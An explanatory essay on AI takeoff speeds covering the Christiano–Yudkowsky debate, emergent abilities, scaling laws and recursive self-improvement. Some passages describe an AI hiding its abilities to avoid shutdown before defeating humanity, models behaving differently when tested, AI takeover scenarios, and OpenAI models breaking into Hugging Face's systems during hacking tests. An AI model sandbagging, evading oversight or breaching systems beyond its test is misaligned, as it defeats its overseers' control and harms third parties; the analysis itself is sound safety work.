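Competition with humans might create a threshold. A machine that improves from slightly worse than a person to slightly better may go from getting no work to getting all of it. However, people vary greatly in skill, and a machine's advantage varies from task to task, so it will overtake different people at different jobs over time.

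I find one version of this argument harder to dismiss. To replace a driver completely, a car has to be good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing cyclists. Cyclists' safety could then jump when such cars became common. People can often use a machine's strengths before it can replace them, as drivers do when a computer gives them directions. But a human driver can't use a computer's reaction speed, and AI Impacts accepts that its reply does not cover such cases.

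It answers the point that a company with one AGI could quickly run a great many copies. The company would already be running many copies of the previous, slightly worse system, so copying can magnify a jump that has already happened but not cause one.

The last argument draws on the leap from ape to human. Human ancestors and chimpanzees separated only about seven million years ago, and humans have since gone to the Moon. AI Impacts doubts that evolution was selecting for anything like the abilities needed for that. Humans may also owe their success more to language, which lets a group share inventions, than to being individually cleverer than apes. The ape-to-human case became central to the best-known argument about takeoff.

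### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano set out the case for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". In late 2021 he and Yudkowsky debated the question in posts and a long online chat. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarised their debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano starts from the idea that if someone can build an impressive thing now, someone could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a good deal. He also thinks people put effort where they expect gains. If a simple change would make an AI ten times more useful, a company that wants to sell it will find that change early, so there should be few large gains left to stumble on.

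He turned this into a forecast about the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one requires 100%. If he is right, governments will experience extraordinary growth, and probably alarm, before the most extreme changes. Even so, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

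Kokotajlo, working with AI Impacts, looked for times when world output broke this pattern by doubling over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. The beginning of farming, around 9000 BC, may be one. Output probably had not doubled in the 24,000 years before growth sped up, but the records are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300, without having doubled in the previous 1,200. This case does not strictly count, because output did double within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Some of the growth after 1300 was also recovery from a fall in output between 1100 and 1300.

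Yudkowsky accepted that worse versions come first but denied that they must have much effect. An hour before Fermi's pile in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did, and it produced almost no power. The Wright brothers' earlier designs did not fly 80% as well as their aeroplane. Yudkowsky also said that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He thought Christiano had moved from "nearly the same technology" to "nearly the same impact" without argument.

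He also thought economic output was a poor source of warning. Regulators and slow institutions can keep a useful invention off the market for years, so AI might destroy the world before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide what it can do. For example, an AI with an ability score of 200 that doubles every six months would take a year to reach the 800 it needs to defeat humanity. If it expects people to switch it off when they find out, its best plan is to act stupid until then, so observers would see slow progress followed by a catastrophe.

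Yudkowsky added that an AI able to improve itself could go from mediocre to excellent at self-improvement within a month, which would leave no time for a four-year doubling.

His main example was the chimpanzee. The step from monkey to chimpanzee roughly quadrupled the number of neurons and produced a cleverer animal. A similar increase from chimpanzee to human led to science and spaceships. He argued from this that some small changes to a mind bring many abilities at once, and that AI developers might discover such a change.

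The gap between chimpanzee and human is about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. If AI progressed at the same relative speed as animal evolution, it would cross that gap in 1.4% of its own history, which in 2021 was about a year.

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so it could leave easy improvements in those abilities unused for a long time, then make rapid progress once the abilities began to help animals survive. AI companies select directly for usefulness. The blog compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but neglects to set up a sales department. When it opens one, its sales rise sharply, but a company that cares about profit would have opened one sooner.

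I find this reply persuasive for abilities that companies train and sell, but less so if general ability comes as a by-product of training for something else, as it did in human evolution. Companies now train for general ability on purpose, though, so they are less likely than evolution to leave such a gain unused for long.

The two also disagreed about what to measure. Yudkowsky doubted that smooth trends showed when dangerous abilities would arrive, so Christiano asked him to name any measure he did care about, such as the money people pay for AI or the jobs it does, and offered to forecast gradual change in that. This settled little, and they spent most of the chat looking for a prediction about the next few years on which they differed. That was hard to find because both expected trends to continue for a while, though Yudkowsky thought they would continue until everyone suddenly died.

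They eventually found one, about when AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would meet a version of this challenge by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave less than 4%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores.

Those systems may not have met every condition of the challenge. If they had, and if the two views of takeoff really implied those percentages, the result would multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by four or more. But someone could expect a smooth takeoff and still be wrong about how fast AI was improving at mathematics. The blog advised readers to move only a little towards Yudkowsky's view if an AI met the challenge, which seems about right.

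### Gradual need not mean slow or safe

*Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post, describes the researcher Tom Davidson's model of gradual takeoff. In that model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by their economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. The post compares this to Mount Everest, which has a continuous slope that nobody would want to ski down. Progress never jumps in the model, but a government that took four years to pass a law would miss the whole transition.

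Christiano has become one of the people most worried about the near future. He co-invented the method of training chatbots on human ratings and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026, in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the full text.

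He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the American army. He said no model could calculate the probability and that any figure was a personal opinion. His own estimate was roughly 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds than that, but thought the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic government action.

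Much of the risk he described lay more than a year away, but in an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

This fits badly with his 2018 forecast about the economy. Suppose superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and world output doubled during 2028. For the forecast to hold, output would have to double between the start of 2024 and the end of 2027, and it is growing far too slowly for that. Either the most extreme growth would have to come several years after superintelligence, or the economic warning he expected would not come. In the second case, Yudkowsky would have been right about slow institutions, even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly.

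Mathematics may already be a small example of such a jump. In his second lecture, as reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued that AI had brought more progress in mathematics during October than in the whole previous decade. Taken literally, that is a jump of about ten years, the smallest that AI Impacts counts. The comparison is loose because nobody has a scale for mathematical progress. But AI's scores on FrontierMath had been rising for months beforehand. As with aircraft and the Atlantic, fairly steady improvement in the tool may have suddenly changed what people could do with it.

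He called the October results an extremely alarming warning and asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He thought machine learning resembled mathematics but was messier and needed more computing power. He did not expect progress to stop by itself in time to help, and he saw no evidence that it would slow within four years.

Some critics thought the alarm might be overdone. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) cites a Gizmodo report that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo considered it cynical to stop at that explanation. Gizmodo also noted that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

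His one-year figure therefore seems to have more than doubled in about two months, although he may not have meant exactly the same event each time. The reasons he gave Patel were how well AI was doing at research in mathematics and computer science, and new evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up. He said he was happy with many of his old predictions but had been most obviously wrong about speed, because things had moved "way faster than I anticipated".

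## Why trained AI systems can surprise the people who train them

Christiano misjudged speed, as anyone forecasting a technology might. AI developers face a further difficulty because of how they make their systems. An engineer can calculate how much load a bridge will carry before building it. An ordinary computer program can sort a list of names because a programmer wrote instructions for sorting. The developers of a neural network write the program that trains it, but they don't write instructions for adding numbers or answering questions in Persian. The network may or may not learn these abilities in training.

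Developers still know a good deal in advance, because they often train for a particular skill, for example by rewarding a model when its code passes a test. They should expect that skill to improve. Surprises come more often from skills that nobody aimed for, or from an intended skill that improves much more than anyone expected.

### Predictable errors, unpredictable skills

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the word that actually came next. The error is 0 if that probability was 100%, about 0.7 if it was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Developers call the average error the loss.

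In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation in training. In simplified form, the scaling law is

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−0.05),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the amount of computation and *a* is a constant that developers work out from small training runs. Ten times more computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so it falls by 11%.

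Other researchers later revised the formula, but curves of this kind have held up well. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the largest value on such a curve is more than ten million times the smallest. A developer can train a few small models, draw the curve and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the computation, but that some abilities were still hard to predict.

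Loss is a poor guide to particular skills. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which means it typically gives the right word a probability of about 13.5%. Ten times more computation lowers the loss to about 1.8 and raises that probability to about 17%, but developers can't tell from either number whether the larger model can add three-digit numbers.

Sums are a tiny part of what people write. If one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those words drops from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.00005. Developers watching the loss curve could not tell that the model had learned arithmetic.

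### Abilities that appeared with size

Wei and his colleagues, most of them at Google, collected examples of skills that did not improve smoothly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on these skills stay at the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then climb steeply.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models had to reach 68 billion, so the threshold depended on how the developers had built and trained the model. On a test covering 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

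GPT-3's developers misjudged why it failed a language test. Even their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, could not reliably tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They suggested that the model's design or training method might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general kind with 540 billion parameters, later passed the test without that change.

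Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made a similar observation in 2022, which *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes. Ganguli's team wrote that performance in general is predictable, but performance on a specific task can sometimes appear "quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also criticizes the definition that Wei and his colleagues used. If developers had trained only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would have looked ordinary. How abrupt an ability looks therefore depends partly on which model sizes people train. A company that makes each model ten times larger than the last is more likely to miss the intermediate stages of improvement than one that doubles the size each time.

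### The argument about measurement

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Most used all-or-nothing rules, so if the answer to a sum had five digits, a model that got four of them right scored zero, the same as a model that got none right. When Schaeffer and his colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how accuracy jumps while the probability that the model gives to each correct piece of the answer improves smoothly and predictably.

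A long task shows why. Suppose a job has 50 steps, every step must be right, and the chance of getting a step right is the same each time. Then the chance of finishing the job is that number multiplied by itself 50 times. At 90% per step it is

0.9^50 ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Number of steps the model finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
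| 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 99% | 61% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 78% | 138 |

A tester who tries the whole job 20 times would probably see no successes at 90% accuracy per step, one or two at 95% and about twelve at 99%. The tester would not see the improvement from 50% to 90%, because the whole job would almost never succeed.

Even if Schaeffer and his colleagues are completely right that the underlying progress is smooth, developers could still be surprised. Employers and customers mostly pay for finished work, and a computer attack that fails at its last step does no damage. Anyone who watches only finished tasks will see a long period of failure and then rapid success.

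A developer who knew the accuracy per step and the number of steps could calculate the second-to-last column in advance. Few real tasks allow this. Nobody knows how many steps it takes to write a good research paper, for example, and some steps are much harder than others. A better approach is to measure the length of job that the model can finish half the time, as in the right-hand column. This length doubles each time the error rate halves. METR's time horizons measure length in this way, which is one reason they showed steady progress when scores on any single long task would have stayed near zero.

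The calculation also applies only to a model that cannot recover from a mistake. If a model is right 90% of the time but can notice a failed step and retry it once with the same odds, it gets 99% of steps right, and its chance of finishing the job rises from 0.5% to 61%. A modest new skill like checking its own work can therefore make a model much better at long tasks.

### Jumps that survived a better measure

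Wei and his colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation and thought it incomplete. On six of their emergent tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores had not improved, but the loss did not help them predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also pointed out that abilities seemed to emerge on many multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers that could earn partial credit.

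Later studies found jumps on smooth measures too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large exam-style tests, measuring accuracy and two scores based on the probabilities the models gave to the answers. All three improved sharply once the loss fell below a certain level. Developers can forecast loss, so this level would be a useful gauge, but they learn where it is only after some model has passed it.

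Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that a flat score can result from two trends that cancel out. As models grew, accuracy on hard questions fell and then rose, while accuracy on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. In an invented example, accuracy across three models goes from 25% to 35% to 30% on easy questions and from 25% to 15% to 20% on hard ones. If the test has equal numbers of each, overall accuracy is 25% every time, which is what guessing would give on a test with four choices. Once accuracy rises on both kinds of question, overall accuracy rises sharply. Wu and Lo sorted questions by difficulty and used this pattern to predict where the sharp rise would begin.

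Chance may matter as well. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random choices made during training. On sums with longer numbers than those in training, the models fell into separate groups, one much better than the other, even on a smooth measure. If large models behave like this, extra size would raise the chance of getting an ability, and no scaling law could predict what one run will produce. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of picking up a skill and one twice as large has a 70% chance. The average over a hundred runs would climb smoothly with size, but a company that can afford only one run would get a model that either has the skill or lacks it.

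*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in AI systems' behaviour but not all of them. Researchers still can't tell which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

### Forecasting an ability before training

In recent studies, researchers have had more success forecasting AI models' average performance than their individual skills. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work by David Owen, who could use the amount of computation used in training to predict models' combined score on a collection of more than 200 tests, but not their scores on the individual tests.

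Performance on some individual tasks does follow a formula. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models performance from the computation used in training and the amount of helpful text supplied with the question. Its formula also fitted models that the researchers had not used to derive it, including models whose training computation differed by a factor of a thousand. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple curve as computation increases. But companies' models differ in many ways besides size, so the paper estimates an upper boundary, roughly the score that the best models reach with a given amount of computation.

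However, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge in January 2026, despite several years of increasingly complicated formulas.

A model's error can fall without raising its score, partly because a multiple-choice test counts only the answer the model chooses. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 35%, but also raises the probability of one tempting wrong answer from 25% to 40%. Its error on the right answer has fallen a lot, but it still chooses the wrong one. A small further change could make it choose the right answer.

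All these methods start from an existing test and can help a developer predict when a model will pass it. They are little help with an ability that nobody has thought to test, and Wei and his colleagues warned that people probably did not know the full range of tasks that language models could perform.

### Sudden learning within one run

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described a striking case of sudden learning. They trained small networks on arithmetic with remainders, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In their best-known experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible problems of one type and kept the other half for testing.

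Within about a thousand training steps, the network solved nearly every problem it had seen, but it was close to guessing on the others, so it had memorised answers without learning the rule. It improved very little on the unseen problems until about 100,000 steps. Its score on them then began to climb, and after about a million steps it solved nearly all of them. The researchers called this delayed improvement grokking. A developer who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the network could not learn the rule.

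In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed the inner workings of a similar network and found that it had been gradually building a general method long before its test score rose. The improvement came when the network dropped its memorised answers. They could track this progress only because they had first worked out the finished method. A developer watching for an unfamiliar ability would not have that knowledge.

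Sudden changes can also occur when a network learns ordinary language. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked properties of a small model's output during one training run, including word length and vocabulary range. Several of these shifted abruptly at the same time, but the shift was not visible in the loss curve.

These networks are tiny compared with commercial ones, and a large model may not acquire a dangerous skill as suddenly. A large model learns many things at different times, so its average error falls smoothly even if it learns some of them abruptly. Developers who test a model halfway through training may therefore learn little about the finished model.

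### Abilities found after release

Some abilities are already there when training ends, and people find them later. In 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues tested a later model in the GPT-3 family on a set of arithmetic problems. It scored 18% when it had to answer at once. Without retraining it, they raised the score to 79% by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each question.

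Wei and his colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting, which shows a model worked examples with the steps written out, beat ordinary prompting only above about 100 billion parameters. A developer who tried the technique on a small model would reasonably have dropped it. Training models to follow written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Soon afterwards, other researchers got this training to work on smaller models with a different design. So the size at which an ability appears can shift as people learn better techniques.

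This still happens with current models. OpenAI reported in 2026 that changing two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places models in unfamiliar game-like environments. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories so it could keep working. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the setup adapted for OpenAI's models is a gain of the same kind.

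Rare successes are easy to miss as well. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during a search of about a thousand runs. The successful run cost under $50, but the researchers could not have known in advance which run that would be. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something on each attempt, ten attempts will reveal the ability about 1% of the time, and a thousand attempts about 63% of the time. Users make far more attempts than testers do, so they may discover abilities that testing missed.

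A good test result shows that a model can do something, but a bad one doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

### What developers had expected

In July 2025, an OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that surprised many people at OpenAI, according to Noam Brown, one of the three researchers on the team. He added that staff at a leading company usually know what the best systems can do months before anyone else. The model was a general reasoning model that OpenAI said it had not trained specifically for the contest. The result surprised outsiders too. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reported that prediction markets had given AI less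 than a 20% chance of winning gold by the end of the year, under slightly stricter conditions. Researchers had been working towards this goal for years, so the surprise was mainly about when it happened.

In March 2026, shortly before its Mythos model appeared, Anthropic described an experiment with Claude Opus 4.6, which had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. Staff asked the model to turn flaws it had found into working attacks, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic wrote that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but that the gap was unlikely to last very long.

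It lasted about a month, until Carlini and colleagues reported on 7 April that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working attacks in the same experiment. They wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have such abilities, and that these came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The skills that help a model repair software also help it attack software.

If Anthropic made 300 attempts with each model, the success rate rose from 0.7% to 60%. That is almost exactly the change in the 50-step table when accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%. All-or-nothing scoring probably made the leap look more abrupt than it was, but errors per step would still have fallen about tenfold, which is a large improvement.

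This was a surprise about the model's ability, and a fairly mild one for Anthropic. The company had predicted the direction of progress and implied that it would happen soon. Its staff may already have seen early results from Mythos when they published the March forecast, since the April article describes about a month of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, called Mythos Preview "a step up" at a time when AI's hacking performance was already improving rapidly.

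Anthropic was more openly surprised by an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Before looking for new flaws in Firefox, its researchers tested whether the model could reproduce old ones, and they wrote that they "were surprised" by how many it managed. They had built this test because Opus 4.5 had solved nearly all of an existing one. Once a model gets everything right, a test can't show further improvement, so developers can no longer track the trend just when the ability is strongest.

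Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that OpenAI also began testing its models on more open problems after they had reached the top of its existing mathematics tests. In May 2026, one of these models disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface. OpenAI discovered the result "while evaluating an unreleased model", according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

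The testers were looking for new mathematics, so they must have thought success was possible, but they learned what the model could do by trying it. Outsiders had expected much less. Alberto Romero recalls in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that the mathematician Daniel Litt said in January that the models of the time were at about the level of a contest problem. Litt was talking about publicly available models, and his description was out of date within four months.

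The much larger release of 6 October came from the same kind of testing. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of computing on average. If the staff had known which problems the model could make progress on, they could have skipped the others. As in May, they were surprised by the model's ability.

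By October, the broad picture had been public for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that the company had announced solutions to more than 100 long-standing problems in September. Mathematicians outside the company were surprised by what the system could do, and that it already existed and had done the work. Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes the number theorist Alex Kontorovich, who had thought the model might slightly improve a known result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Kontorovich wrote that even this would have been a massive breakthrough, and that the actual result went far beyond it.

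An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was unsure whether people would remember the day. In a "punctuated exponential", roon wrote, each peak becomes invisible from a little further away. Growth that comes in bursts can look smooth on a chart covering several years, which helps explain why people who trusted the long-run trend could be surprised by a particular month. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected machine intelligence to keep rising. In September he wrote that he was "concerned no one is prepared" for the consequences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI*.

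A model can also surprise its developers by what it does with an ability they already know about. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it implied that abilities seen in tests carry over to the real world. The incident surprised staff because they had underestimated what the models could do outside the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted the company to suspicious activity beforehand, on 27 June, and that the staff on duty had decided the test did not need to stop.

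## AI that speeds up AI research: how much notice would a runaway give?

The abilities that have surprised AI developers so far include hacking and proving theorems. Skill at AI research is different because it can speed up progress in all the others. An AI system that is good at AI research helps its developers build a better system, which can then help them more. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop, which researchers now usually call recursive self-improvement.

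Researchers at an AI company ask AI agents, systems that work through a task on their own, to write code, run experiments and look for errors. This helps them find better training methods sooner. They use those methods in the next training run and get a better system than they otherwise would have from the same chips. They then hand more of their work to the new system, and the loop repeats.

Better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that matching GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, now takes about one 700th of the computation it took in 2019. They also show why the loop need not lead to the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

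### The loop as a formula

Let *S* be the level of a company's software, so that when *S* doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful AI work. Let *K* be all the research the company has done so far, and suppose that

*S* = *K*^*r*,

where *r* measures how well research pays off. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so doubling *S* doubles the amount of research done each month.

To double *S*, the company has to multiply *K* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the company now does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes

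2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. If *r* is 2, each doubling needs 41% more research than the last and takes 71% of the time. If *r* is exactly 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is below 1, the process slows down.

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. If the first doubling takes six months, the total is 6 / (1 − 2^(1/*r* − 1)) months.

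| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First three doublings | Everything after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 22 months | slows down for ever |
| 1 | the same | 18 months | steady doubling every six months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 16 months | 39 months (55 in all) |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 14½ months | 14½ months (29 in all) |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 13 months | 7 months (20 in all) |

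No real software can become infinitely good, so the totals are the longest the loop could take to reach whatever ceiling exists, if *r* stays constant until then.

Suppose a company has an *r* of 1.5 and its board meets every three months. At the first meeting, the software would be about 1.4 times as good as at the start. It would be about 190 times as good at the eighth meeting, two years in, and about 2,700 times as good at the ninth. The formula reaches infinity before the tenth. This growth doesn't include a jump by AI Impacts' definition, but the board members would probably remember the last six months as one.

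The early months look harmless whatever *r* is. The first three doublings take 22 months if *r* is 0.8 and 13 months if it is 2, although by then progress is slowing in the first case and the singularity is seven months away in the second. A company with noisy measurements might need all three doublings to be sure which case it was in.

### Estimates of *r*

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is the first growth rate divided by the second. Cunningham and colleagues take both rates from published figures. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year. Staff and computing power for research have also been growing roughly threefold a year. That makes *r* equal to 1, the dividing line between slowing down and running away, though it is exactly 1 partly because the figures are rounded.

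Other published estimates of the yearly gain differ a lot. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including one by a team under Hans Gundlach, who found that methods had improved more for large training runs than for small ones. A team under Parker Whitfill and a later Epoch AI article looked at the whole development process as well as the first stage of training. If research effort triples each year, the estimates give these values of *r*:

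| Estimate | Yearly gain from better methods | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach's team, small training runs | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach's team, largest training runs | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill's team, whole process | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, 2026, whole process | 10 times | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. If it only doubled each year, a threefold yearly gain would mean an *r* of 1.6.

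Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought were about as unsure in 2025. They let *r* start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and allowed it to fall as software neared its limits. They thought full automation of AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, and gave about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

The published evidence isn't enough to tell whether *r* is above 1, and no one knows how long past values will hold. Most of the estimates cover years when people did nearly all the research, and the easiest improvements may already be gone.

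The formula also assumes that AI does all the research. At present AI does only part of it, so doubling *S* less than doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much a better AI system adds to research effort. They measure systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more computation, or methods that are 15% better. If *r* is 1, the company needs 15% more research effort to find those methods, so the loop can sustain itself only if each new point adds at least 15% to research effort.

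Cunningham and colleagues estimate that engineers' productivity actually rises by about 9% for each point a model gains. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably below 9%.

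If it were 9%, a doubling of *S* would raise research effort about 1.5 times. With no new chips or staff, each doubling would then take about a third longer than the last. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and they expect it to be rising, so they don't rule out a runaway soon.

### What could slow the loop

Limited computing power is probably the most important thing that would slow a runaway. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing for the training runs behind its products and the rest mainly for experiments. If a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, a thousand automated researchers will still get 100 results a month. They may choose better experiments, but how much that would help is unclear. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra research labour can make up for scarce computing, but their results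 were inconclusive.

Large training runs also take weeks. In the example with an *r* of 1.5, the tenth doubling takes about three weeks, which may be shorter than one run. Gains would then have to come from smaller runs or from changes to already trained systems. If many new methods help only in very large runs, as Gundlach's results suggest, a company that stops buying chips will eventually get little from better software.

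Tasks that are hard to automate also limit the speedup. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours and AI does 90 of them instantly. People still need 10 hours for the rest, so the project can go only ten times as fast, however good AI gets at the other 90. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

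The same arithmetic can also produce a sudden speed-up. Suppose AI takes over one more of the 100 hours every month. Going from 50 hours to 51 raises the speed of research from 2 times to 2.04 times its old pace, while going from 98 to 99 raises it from 50 times to 100 times. The staff would have seen the same small change each month, and the early changes would have barely sped up their research.

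Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Suppose training requires two processes that cost $1 million each, and AI is good at improving only the second. When AI makes the second process ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from $2 million to $1.1 million. Another tenfold improvement saves just $90,000. Someone watching the total during the first improvement could easily mistake the drop for the start of a runaway.

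Better AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. This second loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do it alone. It should also be slower, and so give more notice, because building a data centre takes longer than changing a program.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing and training methods, internal surveys and about fifteen interviews with key staff.

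Their main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the evidence they were free to publish. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

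METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that number. These findings led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward. Most of the gain came from AI assisting people, but there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

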